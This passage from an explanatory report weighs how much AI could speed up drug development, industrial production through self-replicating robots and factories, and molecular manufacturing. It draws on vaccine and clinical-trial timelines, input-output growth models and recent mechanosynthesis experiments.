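Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. The design took less than 1 percent of the time between the genome's publication and the authorisation, so designing the vaccine faster could have saved at most two days. Moderna could work so quickly because researchers had spent years learning to deliver messenger RNA (mRNA) into cells and studying related coronaviruses.

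Governments shortened the rest of the process by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that the money might be wasted. Companies overlapped the trial phases instead of stopping to plan and finance each one, and regulators examined data as they arrived. Amodei puts the time to approval at nine months, which is roughly the time from the first volunteer's injection in March to emergency authorisation.

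The disease also made a fast trial possible. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July and enrolled about 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 had caught COVID-19 after the vaccine should have taken effect, 162 of them in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Enough people fell ill within months because the virus was spreading fast, and the vaccine worked well enough to make the difference obvious. If infections had been a tenth as common, the companies would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long to record the same number of cases.

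Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Pfizer gave two doses three weeks apart and counted cases from a week after the second, so two months would have left only about one month for recruiting volunteers, counting infections and everything else. Regulators would probably have had to accept antibody levels as evidence or allow researchers to infect volunteers deliberately. A shorter trial would also have provided even less evidence about how long protection lasted. Doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only in 2021, after millions had received the vaccines.

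Few other diseases offer such favourable conditions. An equally urgent effort against Alzheimer's could recruit participants faster and overlap trial phases, but the AHEAD 3-45 trial would still have to treat each participant for four years.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in Takeda's phase 3 trials. AIAIAI.FYI expects an FDA decision in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do for a drug to qualify.

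Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills people two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. It also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

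How much faster that was than usual depends on the baseline. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years to reach a candidate, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives 3 to 5, and Hebenstreit and colleagues cite at least 5 to 6. These figures imply a speed-up of 1.7x to 4x, though they may not all start from the same point. Even the largest saving, 4.5 years, would make a 13-year development only about 1.5x faster.

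In the phase 2a trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives the doses as 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day and 60 milligrams once a day. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. The rare side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

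The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to a patient.

This is promising because the disease normally gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and the published paper, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the gain. The true average gain could be too small for patients to notice, or almost twice the measured gain. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether people live longer.

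Insilico announced the drug candidate rentosertib in February 2021, after 18 months of AI-assisted discovery. More than five years later, in July 2026, PharmaVoice reported that rentosertib was moving into a 52-week phase 3 trial in China, which could show whether the drug works.

Other results have been mixed. Recursion, another AI drug company, tested a treatment for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. It appeared safe, but there was little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past phase 1.

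Recursion has had a better result with REC-4881. The company used AI to identify this existing Takeda compound as a possible treatment for an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel. After three months, the median patient's burden of growths had fallen by 43 percent. The trial has no placebo group and should finish in 2027.

AI has also helped design treatments for individual patients. Moderna and Merck use it to choose which features of each person's skin cancer an mRNA treatment should teach the immune system to attack. Patients receive the treatment with the existing drug Keytruda. In 2026 the companies announced that a phase 3 trial had met its main goal of delaying the cancer's return. Primack and Rychlewski describe this as AI making decisions for individuals rather than wholesale drug development. The result is still good evidence that AI can do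 one step in designing a treatment that works.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of candidates from companies that specialise in AI succeeded in phase 1 and about 40 percent in phase 2. The phase 2 figure came from a small sample and was similar to past industry averages. If the phase 1 success rate rose from 52 to 85 percent and nothing else changed, a candidate's chance of approval would rise from about 8 to 13 percent. Companies would get more drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would take as long to develop as before.

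Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, and AI seems good at designing molecules with suitable chemical properties. Most drugs fail in phase 2, where researchers find out whether blocking the target helps the patient.

### Amodei's forecast and its critics

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many began as small projects that others considered unpromising. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent, not of money or laboratory time, limits the rate of these discoveries, and that far more talent could make them at least ten times as fast.

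This is reasonable evidence that talent matters, but it has other explanations. Scientists who have made one great discovery find it easier to attract the money, equipment and excellent students that help them make the next. People also remember the cheap projects that succeeded and forget the many that failed. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because so much work could happen in parallel, but he is very sceptical of a century's progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

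For medicine, the forecast depends heavily on the length of trials. If powerful AI discovered a drug on its first day and the drug then spent the usual 10.5 years in trials and review, doctors could not prescribe it within the decade. The first evidence that it worked might come at the end of phase 2, after about six years. A tenfold increase in basic discoveries could therefore produce far less than a tenfold increase in treatments in that decade. Amodei, however, expects very effective drugs to need only about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts to get each one right.

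Jack Scannell, who runs a biotechnology company and used to analyse the drug industry for investors, doubts that faster discovery will help as much as people expect. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says that around 90 percent of drug projects fail when tested in people, though nearly all of them had presumably worked well in mice and cells. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 until around 2010, a decline that Scannell and colleagues named Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards) in 2012. The number has been roughly flat since 2010.

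Over the same decades, reading DNA and testing compounds became enormously cheaper. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, attributes the contrast to how well laboratory tests predict results in people. The paper measures this predictive validity as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. It finds that raising the correlation by 0.1 can do more good than testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates.

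A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that test scores and real benefits both follow bell curves, and a company picks the candidate with the best score. If the correlation between scores and benefits is 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates will on average have a real benefit 1.62 standard deviations above that of a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates raises this to 1.93, and raising the correlation to 0.6 with 1,000 candidates gives 1.94. With the original test, the company would have to test a million candidates to do as well as it would with 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.75.

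Changes in how researchers test compounds have both hindered and helped drug discovery. In the 1930s, researchers looking for antibiotics tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals and had more success than companies that tested about ten million against isolated targets around 2000. Work on drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly was impractical until scientists learned to make the virus's RNA copy itself in laboratory cells, after which they developed drugs that cure most patients.

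Scannell warns that feeding AI with data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, similarly thinks AI has become good at designing molecules, but often for the wrong biological targets, according to Shaywitz's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Chemists already know more than a million molecules that act on biological targets, yet only thousands of drugs are on the market.

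*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), by Shaywitz, Scannell and others, compares equal improvements at different stages of development and finds that raising the success rate in clinical trials, especially around phase 2, helps most. Much AI work instead focuses on finding molecules, where data are plentiful and feedback is quick.

This history, like Jones's point about computers in economics, is weaker evidence about the AI Amodei has in mind, which would also choose targets, invent measurements and build better laboratory models. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that combine AI with realistic models of disease. But researchers can't be sure a new model predicts results in people until they have tested several drugs in people, so improving the models also requires clinical trials.

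Ageing is an extreme case. A trial could show fairly quickly that a drug reduces deaths in old age. Suppose 10,000 people aged about 70 each have a 2 percent chance of dying each year, and half of them take a drug that halves the risk. After one year, about 100 untreated people and 50 treated people would have died, too large a difference to be explained by chance. But showing that a drug lets 30-year-olds live to 150 would take 120 years. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological measure of ageing, so that researchers can test treatments without waiting for people to die.

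### Fewer and shorter trials

Choosing better drug targets would reduce the number of failed trials. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed, according to deepphenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*. If that raised the chance of approval from 8 to 21 percent, a company would need about 5 candidates per approved drug instead of 13. This would save years when researchers have to learn from one failure before making the next attempt. But a drug with a good target can still fail because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed.

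A biomarker, a biological sign such as the level of a substance in the blood, can shorten a drug trial's follow-up. In the 1990s, doctors began to judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in patients' blood, which can fall within weeks, instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS or die. The FDA approved one of these drugs, indinavir, in 42 days.

A drug can improve a biomarker and still harm patients. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 70 percent. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of 15,000 people because more people were dying in the group taking the drug than in the control group. An AI system that searched for drugs to raise HDL would have rated torcetrapib very highly.

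The possible savings are large when combined. A hypothetical drug takes 14 years to develop: 4 for discovery and preclinical work, 5.5 for preparing trials, recruiting patients and waiting between phases, 3.5 for follow-up and 1 for review. If AI cuts discovery and preclinical work to one year, the total falls to 11 years, a speed-up of 1.3x. If trial reform then cuts preparation, recruitment and waiting to 18 months and review to six months, the total falls to 6.5 years, or 2.2x. A biomarker that reduces follow-up to one year brings the total down to 4 years, or 3.5x. A tenfold speed-up would require completing all of these stages in 17 months.

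Trial reform needs agreement from regulators and hospitals more than it needs better AI. Biomarkers need both good science and long validation studies. Shaywitz, who worked on biomarkers at Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of evidence before stopping a project because of a biomarker result. Regulators ask for far more before they accept a biomarker as the main result of a trial.

Companies also have less reason to pay for this work than for a new drug. They can patent a molecule, but competitors can often use a better biomarker or disease model once it is public. Shaywitz suggests that governments, charities and groups of companies share the cost. They could start the long studies now, so the results would be ready when AI produces many more candidates to test.

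## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Outside medicine, where robots can't make a patient's disease progress faster, much of the delay in physical fields comes from work that people do by hand. TSMC blamed the late start of its Arizona factory on a shortage of skilled installers, the A-Lab's robots could not regrind a failed sample, and people still carry out many of the biology experiments that AI systems plan. Cheap robot labour would ease all of these bottlenecks at once, so the outlook for chips, power plants, materials and laboratory biology depends heavily on when that labour arrives and how quickly its supply grows.

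If robots and factories could build more robots and factories without human labour, physical production could grow very quickly and sustain its own growth. This would be an industrial explosion. The doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots or factories takes to double, measures its speed.

Even a few doublings in the number of laboratories could speed up research a great deal. In the equal-weights formula for thinking and experiments, with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking makes research only 2x faster if the number of experiments stays the same. If laboratories also double three times, and so run eight times as many experiments, research becomes about 15x faster.

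The technology would count as achieved when a group of factories first built a working copy of itself, including the robots, without human labour. One test would take as long as building the copy, probably a year or more with today's methods.

### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It could watch each worker through a phone or other sensors, advise them in real time and coordinate many people on a complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would produce about twice as much and better-run firms three times as much. Office workers who moved to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

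The 10x gain looks hard to achieve quickly. Ten times the output would need roughly ten times the steel and electricity, unless factories wasted much less. The best firms also owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply. David Manheim objects that the estimate could instead be too low, because it assumes workers' productivity follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the average, bringing everyone up to their level would gain far more than 2x.

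In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A group of factories could together make everything they contain, so no single robot would need to copy itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another might make the machines that wind them. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which much smaller machines might double in number in days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion. Developers have far more recordings of office work than of physical work, which is expensive to record. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to manufacture millions of copies of a perfect robot.

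### Two estimates of the doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first robot doubling time in two ways. In both, they assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

One estimate starts with American manufacturers, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using buildings and equipment worth $5.4 trillion. If all of that value had gone into more buildings and equipment, doubling them would have taken about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6). Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, though building complex factories quickly would add costs. The final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

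The other method, to which Davidson and Hadshar give less weight, estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night (3x) and was as good as the best workers (2x) would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those within weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

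These adjustments are rough. The main text of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests a doubling time of about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". The paper also notes that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw materials and workers from a much larger economy, which an economy-wide expansion could not do. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

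Growth could also accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each. The stock would then grow 512-fold in 5.25 years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate. They found no trustworthy data on how quickly the cost of robots falls as more are made, so the acceleration is much more speculative than the starting speed.

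### What industries need from one another

The factory estimate counts a dollar's worth of biscuits the same as a dollar's worth of machine tools, and leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, avoids both problems in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts based on input-output tables.

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of the metal. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to predict American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

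The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate of such an economy if it reinvests everything. For example, an economy might have only two industries, steelworks and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. In a year, one machine can make either 10 tonnes of steel or one new machine, and each new machine contains 5 tonnes of steel.

A stock of 150 machines grows fastest with 50 in the steelworks and 100 in the machine shops. The steelworks produce 500 tonnes a year, exactly enough for 100 new machines. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 100/150, or 67 percent a year. If new machines immediately start helping to make others, the stock doubles in ln 2/0.67, or 1.04 years. With 75 machines in each industry, half of the steel goes unused and the growth rate falls to 50 percent.

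Wear and installation delays lengthen the doubling time. It rises to 1.2 years if a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and to about 1.35 years if none wear out but each takes six months to install.

For a whole economy, the calculation is:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, *A* gives the materials and services used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the buildings and equipment needed. A computer finds the growth rate *g*, and the mix of industries, at which the economy uses everything it makes. Binder's model uses 398 of the 402 industries in the American tables for 2017 and adds new industries for robots and AI computing.

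Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. The table gives the resulting doubling times, and each row includes the effects of the rows above it.

| Included in the model | Current operating hours | Round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and AI computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
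| Mining and energy that need twice as much equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month average allows for about a year of construction, because builders install some of the materials near the end. Even average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment give a doubling time of about 1.5 years, assuming round-the-clock staffing and no extra mining costs.

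In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4 percent of output and data centres for 0.5 percent, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. Binder concludes in the later article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth much. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows such an increase lengthening the doubling time substantially, from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current operating hours.

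Binder has since estimated how much faster the economy could grow by changing its methods, without new inventions. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since lasting 30 years adds little to a machine's value when the economy doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill employed far more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage if robot workers are cheap. Binder estimates that these changes together would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but is much less certain of some of them than others.

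### A slower start

These doubling times apply to an economy that already makes the fastest-growing mix of goods. Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of its output, compared with 17 percent in that mix.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one to the other while keeping people's consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity output takes much longer to double, because the industry is already large and each new power station needs a lot of equipment. With round-the-clock operation and no construction delays, it doubles in 2.4 years. If construction delays average half a year and the economy reinvests half of its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes another 2.3.

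Investors would not need to commit much of the economy's output at first. In a simpler model, investing 13 percent of national output in automated industry each year doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1 percent a year still doubles it in about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from reinvesting what the automated factories produce.

For research, which resources grow first may matter more than total growth. A materials laboratory could use its first hundred robots long before the electricity supply had doubled. Builders of fusion machines and chip factories would benefit later because they need large amounts of steel, power and specialised equipment.

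### The energy payback limit

Energy sets a separate limit. An energy source's payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If new solar panels had to supply all the energy to make more panels, their number would take at least 0.69 (ln 2) times the payback time to double, even if nothing else slowed production.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* cites a review that puts the energy payback time of solar panels at one to four years, which implies a minimum doubling time of between 8 months and 2.8 years. Adding batteries to keep factories running at night would lengthen the doubling time. Burning fossil fuels would avoid this limit for a while, but Binder calculates that there isn't enough recoverable oil to build much more than twice today's stock of buildings and equipment. Coal would last far longer, but burning it would severely damage the climate. In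 the input-output model, a grid of solar panels with four hours of battery storage gives a doubling time, before construction delays, of about 1.9 years at 2023 costs and about 1.5 years at costs projected for 2030.

Today's solar panels take so much energy to make partly because they must last 25 years outdoors. Binder has sketched a system of thin panels, batteries and power lines meant to last only one year. With 1,000 kilometres of transmission, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. When the factories that make the system and the time to build them are included, its capacity could double in about 16 days at the fastest.

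This is a theoretical limit for one industry, and the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed at scale. The commenter also notes that a very light panel is useless if the first storm destroys it. But the calculation does show that physics allows shorter payback times than those of present panels. Robots and computer chips, with their long supply chains, might set a tighter limit.

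### What the forecasts assume

The most important assumption is that AI can already do all the physical work. Binder, posting as djbinder, says that the model assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is finished. It therefore estimates what would happen after the main technical problem is solved, but not how long solving it would take.

A few tasks might be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because workers whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. By then, AI would probably have learned to do those tasks too. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, but the argument holds only if people can switch jobs, and a cashier can't quickly learn to repair a lithography machine.

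The last tasks to automate may also be the hardest. Jones and Tonetti find that "weak links", the slowly improving tasks that machines have not taken over, have held back economic growth. They roughly estimate that firms have historically automated around 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in a little over four years, but at the historical rate firms would automate only about 8 percent of the remaining tasks in that time. Binder's argument therefore depends on AI automating these tasks much faster than people have. That is plausible for AI that can already do the other 19 tasks in 20, but it is hard to infer from past data.

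Specialised inputs are another possible bottleneck. One reader of the series thought advanced chips might be the main one, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of total equipment and that manufacturers could compensate for long waits by building more capacity in advance, but had not investigated this in detail. The reply is stronger for an economy that already has the right mix of industries than for the first few years. Lithography's tiny share of output in dollars does not reflect its dependence on a single company, ASML, which makes all of the most advanced machines. Binder also acknowledges that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times more computing power per worker than the model assumes.

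Raw materials look like less of a constraint. Mining is only about 1 percent of American output, so even large increases in mining costs would have a modest effect. Copper ore would get worse as miners used up the best deposits, but manufacturers could often switch to aluminium, which is abundant. A few materials, such as the dysprosium in powerful magnets, would be harder to replace.

Owners would have to reinvest most of what the factories made. People now consume about 80 percent of output, and Davidson says in the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* that robots would multiply only a fifth as fast if this continued. When a reader asked who would buy a car every other day, Binder answered partly that ordinary demand is far from satisfied, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Competition could also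 push reinvestment up. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and each could grow 80 percent a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half of its output would still double about every 20 months.

Governments could refuse permission, but Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and stronger than its neighbours. Even without a ban, governments could cause delays. Local opposition already holds up data centres, and an economy that doubled every year would need vastly more mines, factories and power lines. Binder's model includes the time needed to build a factory but leaves out delays from disputes over its location.

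A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. The tables are good evidence that existing industrial methods could support very fast growth without human labour, but they can't show when robots will be able to do the work or whether people will let robots do it.

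### What robots can do now

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Industrial robots have long been precise and strong, but most repeat a programmed movement and cope badly if a part is in the wrong place. AI has begun to change this. Binder notes that robots trained on recordings of people operating them by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

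Robots also improve with practice. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on a model that learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. It could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failures. Tests are quick because it takes only minutes to find out whether a robot has folded a shirt.

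Humanoid robots so far do a narrow range of factory work. Figure, an American robot maker, reported the same month that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers were putting humanoids to work on trial factory lines in August 2026. At a Beijing trade fair that month, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt.

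Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids manufacturers are shipping. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | more than 30,000 from China |
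| Head of a Chinese industry body | more than 40,000 from China |

The IDC figure is from Gasgoo's *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), the last figure is from 廖, and the others are from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its full-year 2026 forecast for Chinese shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

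IDC puts growth over the year at 432 percent, so shipments doubled about every five months. That is faster than in Binder's model, but it isn't an industrial explosion, because people built these robots with parts from existing suppliers and fast growth is easy from a tiny base. Going from 50,000 robots a year to 10 million would take another 200-fold increase. Epoch AI considers 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

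Price may be less of an obstacle than skill. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working 24 hours a day would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced someone who costs $30 an hour. A $100,000 robot working at half a person's speed for 16 hours a day would take about 14 months. That could still be a good investment, but only if the robot could do the whole job.

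More robots could also ease the shortage of training data. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, in 2024, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings. If 50,000 robots each recorded ten hours of useful work a day, they would collect 50 times that amount daily. But many of today's humanoids don't do such useful work, and the recordings would need to cover varied tasks, because a thousand hours of sorting phones would teach a robot little about repairing a pump.

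The nearest thing to a self-copying factory is a plant near Mount Fuji run by the Japanese company FANUC. Robots there have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But the plant doesn't mine ore, make computer chips or put up its own buildings, and people elsewhere still do much of that work. A closed production loop would have to include all these steps and the repair of every machine involved.

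Reliability will be a good measure of progress towards a factory that builds copies of itself without human labour. A robot that needs five minutes of human help every hour takes up a twelfth of a person's time, so one person could look after at most 12 robots. If it needed five minutes a day, the limit would be 288. Shipment figures don't show how often people have to step in.

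## Molecular manufacturing and brain emulation

Nobody has built a molecular factory or emulated a human brain, so forecasters have no past pace to multiply by a speed-up factor. They have to work out what the steps would be and how long each would take.

JS Denain and Anson Ho call for such work in their July 2026 essay on AI futurism, which Epoch AI published as their views alone. They start from Ajeya Cotra's prediction that superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of taking over invention. They split such predictions into two claims. The first, which they find plausible, is that automating AI research would quickly produce systems far better than human experts. The second, which their method is meant to test, is that enough of these systems could build almost anything within a couple of years.

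The method is to define one technology, fix some assumptions about AI and estimate the time or resources needed. The technology might be a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them. One assumption might be that each AI worker can do any remote job and runs on one H100 chip. Repeating it with faster workers or better equipment shows how much the estimate depends on each assumption.

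Some people object that the future is too uncertain for this. Epoch AI answers with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The argument rests on one equation:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. Ignoring air resistance and gravity during the climb, a rocket using this fuel needs about 13 tonnes at launch for each tonne that reaches Earth's escape velocity of 11.2 kilometres a second. A gunpowder rocket, with an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre a second, would need more than 70,000 tonnes. The other success is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay signals around the world with three satellites that stay fixed in the sky above the equator. He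 proposed this about 19 years before it was achieved, though he imagined crewed space stations.

Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples to suit their argument, and that a list of failed proposals might look much worse. Both successes also showed what physics allowed but not when anyone would build it. Tsiolkovsky, for example, could not have worked out from the rocket equation that a wartime missile programme would reach space in 1944.

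Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest instead modelling a billion AI systems that only match the best human experts. If those could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. But if the experts would need decades, a superintelligence might still succeed quickly.

### Drexler's molecular factory

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the idea could not work. Baum (2003) presents four letters between them in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

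Drexler's goal is a desktop-sized factory that builds large objects, including more factories, to atomic precision. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at random. In Drexler's factory, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis. Most unwanted reactions would never happen because the molecules involved would never meet. Conveyors would carry the resulting parts to larger machines for assembly.

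Small machines can also work very fast. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. Drexler calculated that each device could perform about a million operations a second. Even so, one device that added two carbon atoms at a time would need about 800 billion years to make a kilogram of diamond. Finishing in an hour would take about 7 million billion devices. The devices would therefore have to build more devices, and starting from one, their number would have to double about 53 times.

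Smalley objected that a tool would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design had no fingers, because each atom's bonds to its neighbours would hold it in place. Smalley then argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He said reliable control would need something like an enzyme, and the enzymes we know work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably by mechanosynthesis.

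### What experiments have shown

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now made some of these reactions work in a vacuum. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe placing pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon chip at 4 kelvin. The chip hangs above a surface dotted with tall molecules, each of which holds a carbon pair under a protective iodine atom. The researchers:

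1. remove two hydrogen atoms from the target spot on the chip
2. remove the iodine from one of the molecules
3. line up the molecule with the target and switch off the voltage
4. bring the two together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair
5. pull them apart, which leaves the carbon on the chip.

The molecules also serve as the probes of a scanning tunnelling microscope, so the researchers can inspect the spot before and after each reaction.

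The first carbon pair bonded as intended in 184 of 197 attempts. The team also arranged nine pairs in an X and joined two pairs into a chain of four atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates between 84 and 97 percent. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the whole pattern.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tested two versions of a tool for removing silicon atoms. The first sometimes left carbon behind instead, so they could aim for a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. For the second, they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs. This version removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

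Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics website sympathetic to Drexler, concludes that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections have proved to be design problems in these systems rather than fundamental barriers. That seems right, but Smalley's list of reactions is still short, since all of these reactions take place on silicon and involve only a few kinds of atom.

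Reliability is also far below what a factory would need. A run of 163 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. For a part that took a million steps to come out perfect half the time, fewer than one step in a million could fail, unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues have begun to work on repair by removing silicon atoms that an earlier step had misplaced.

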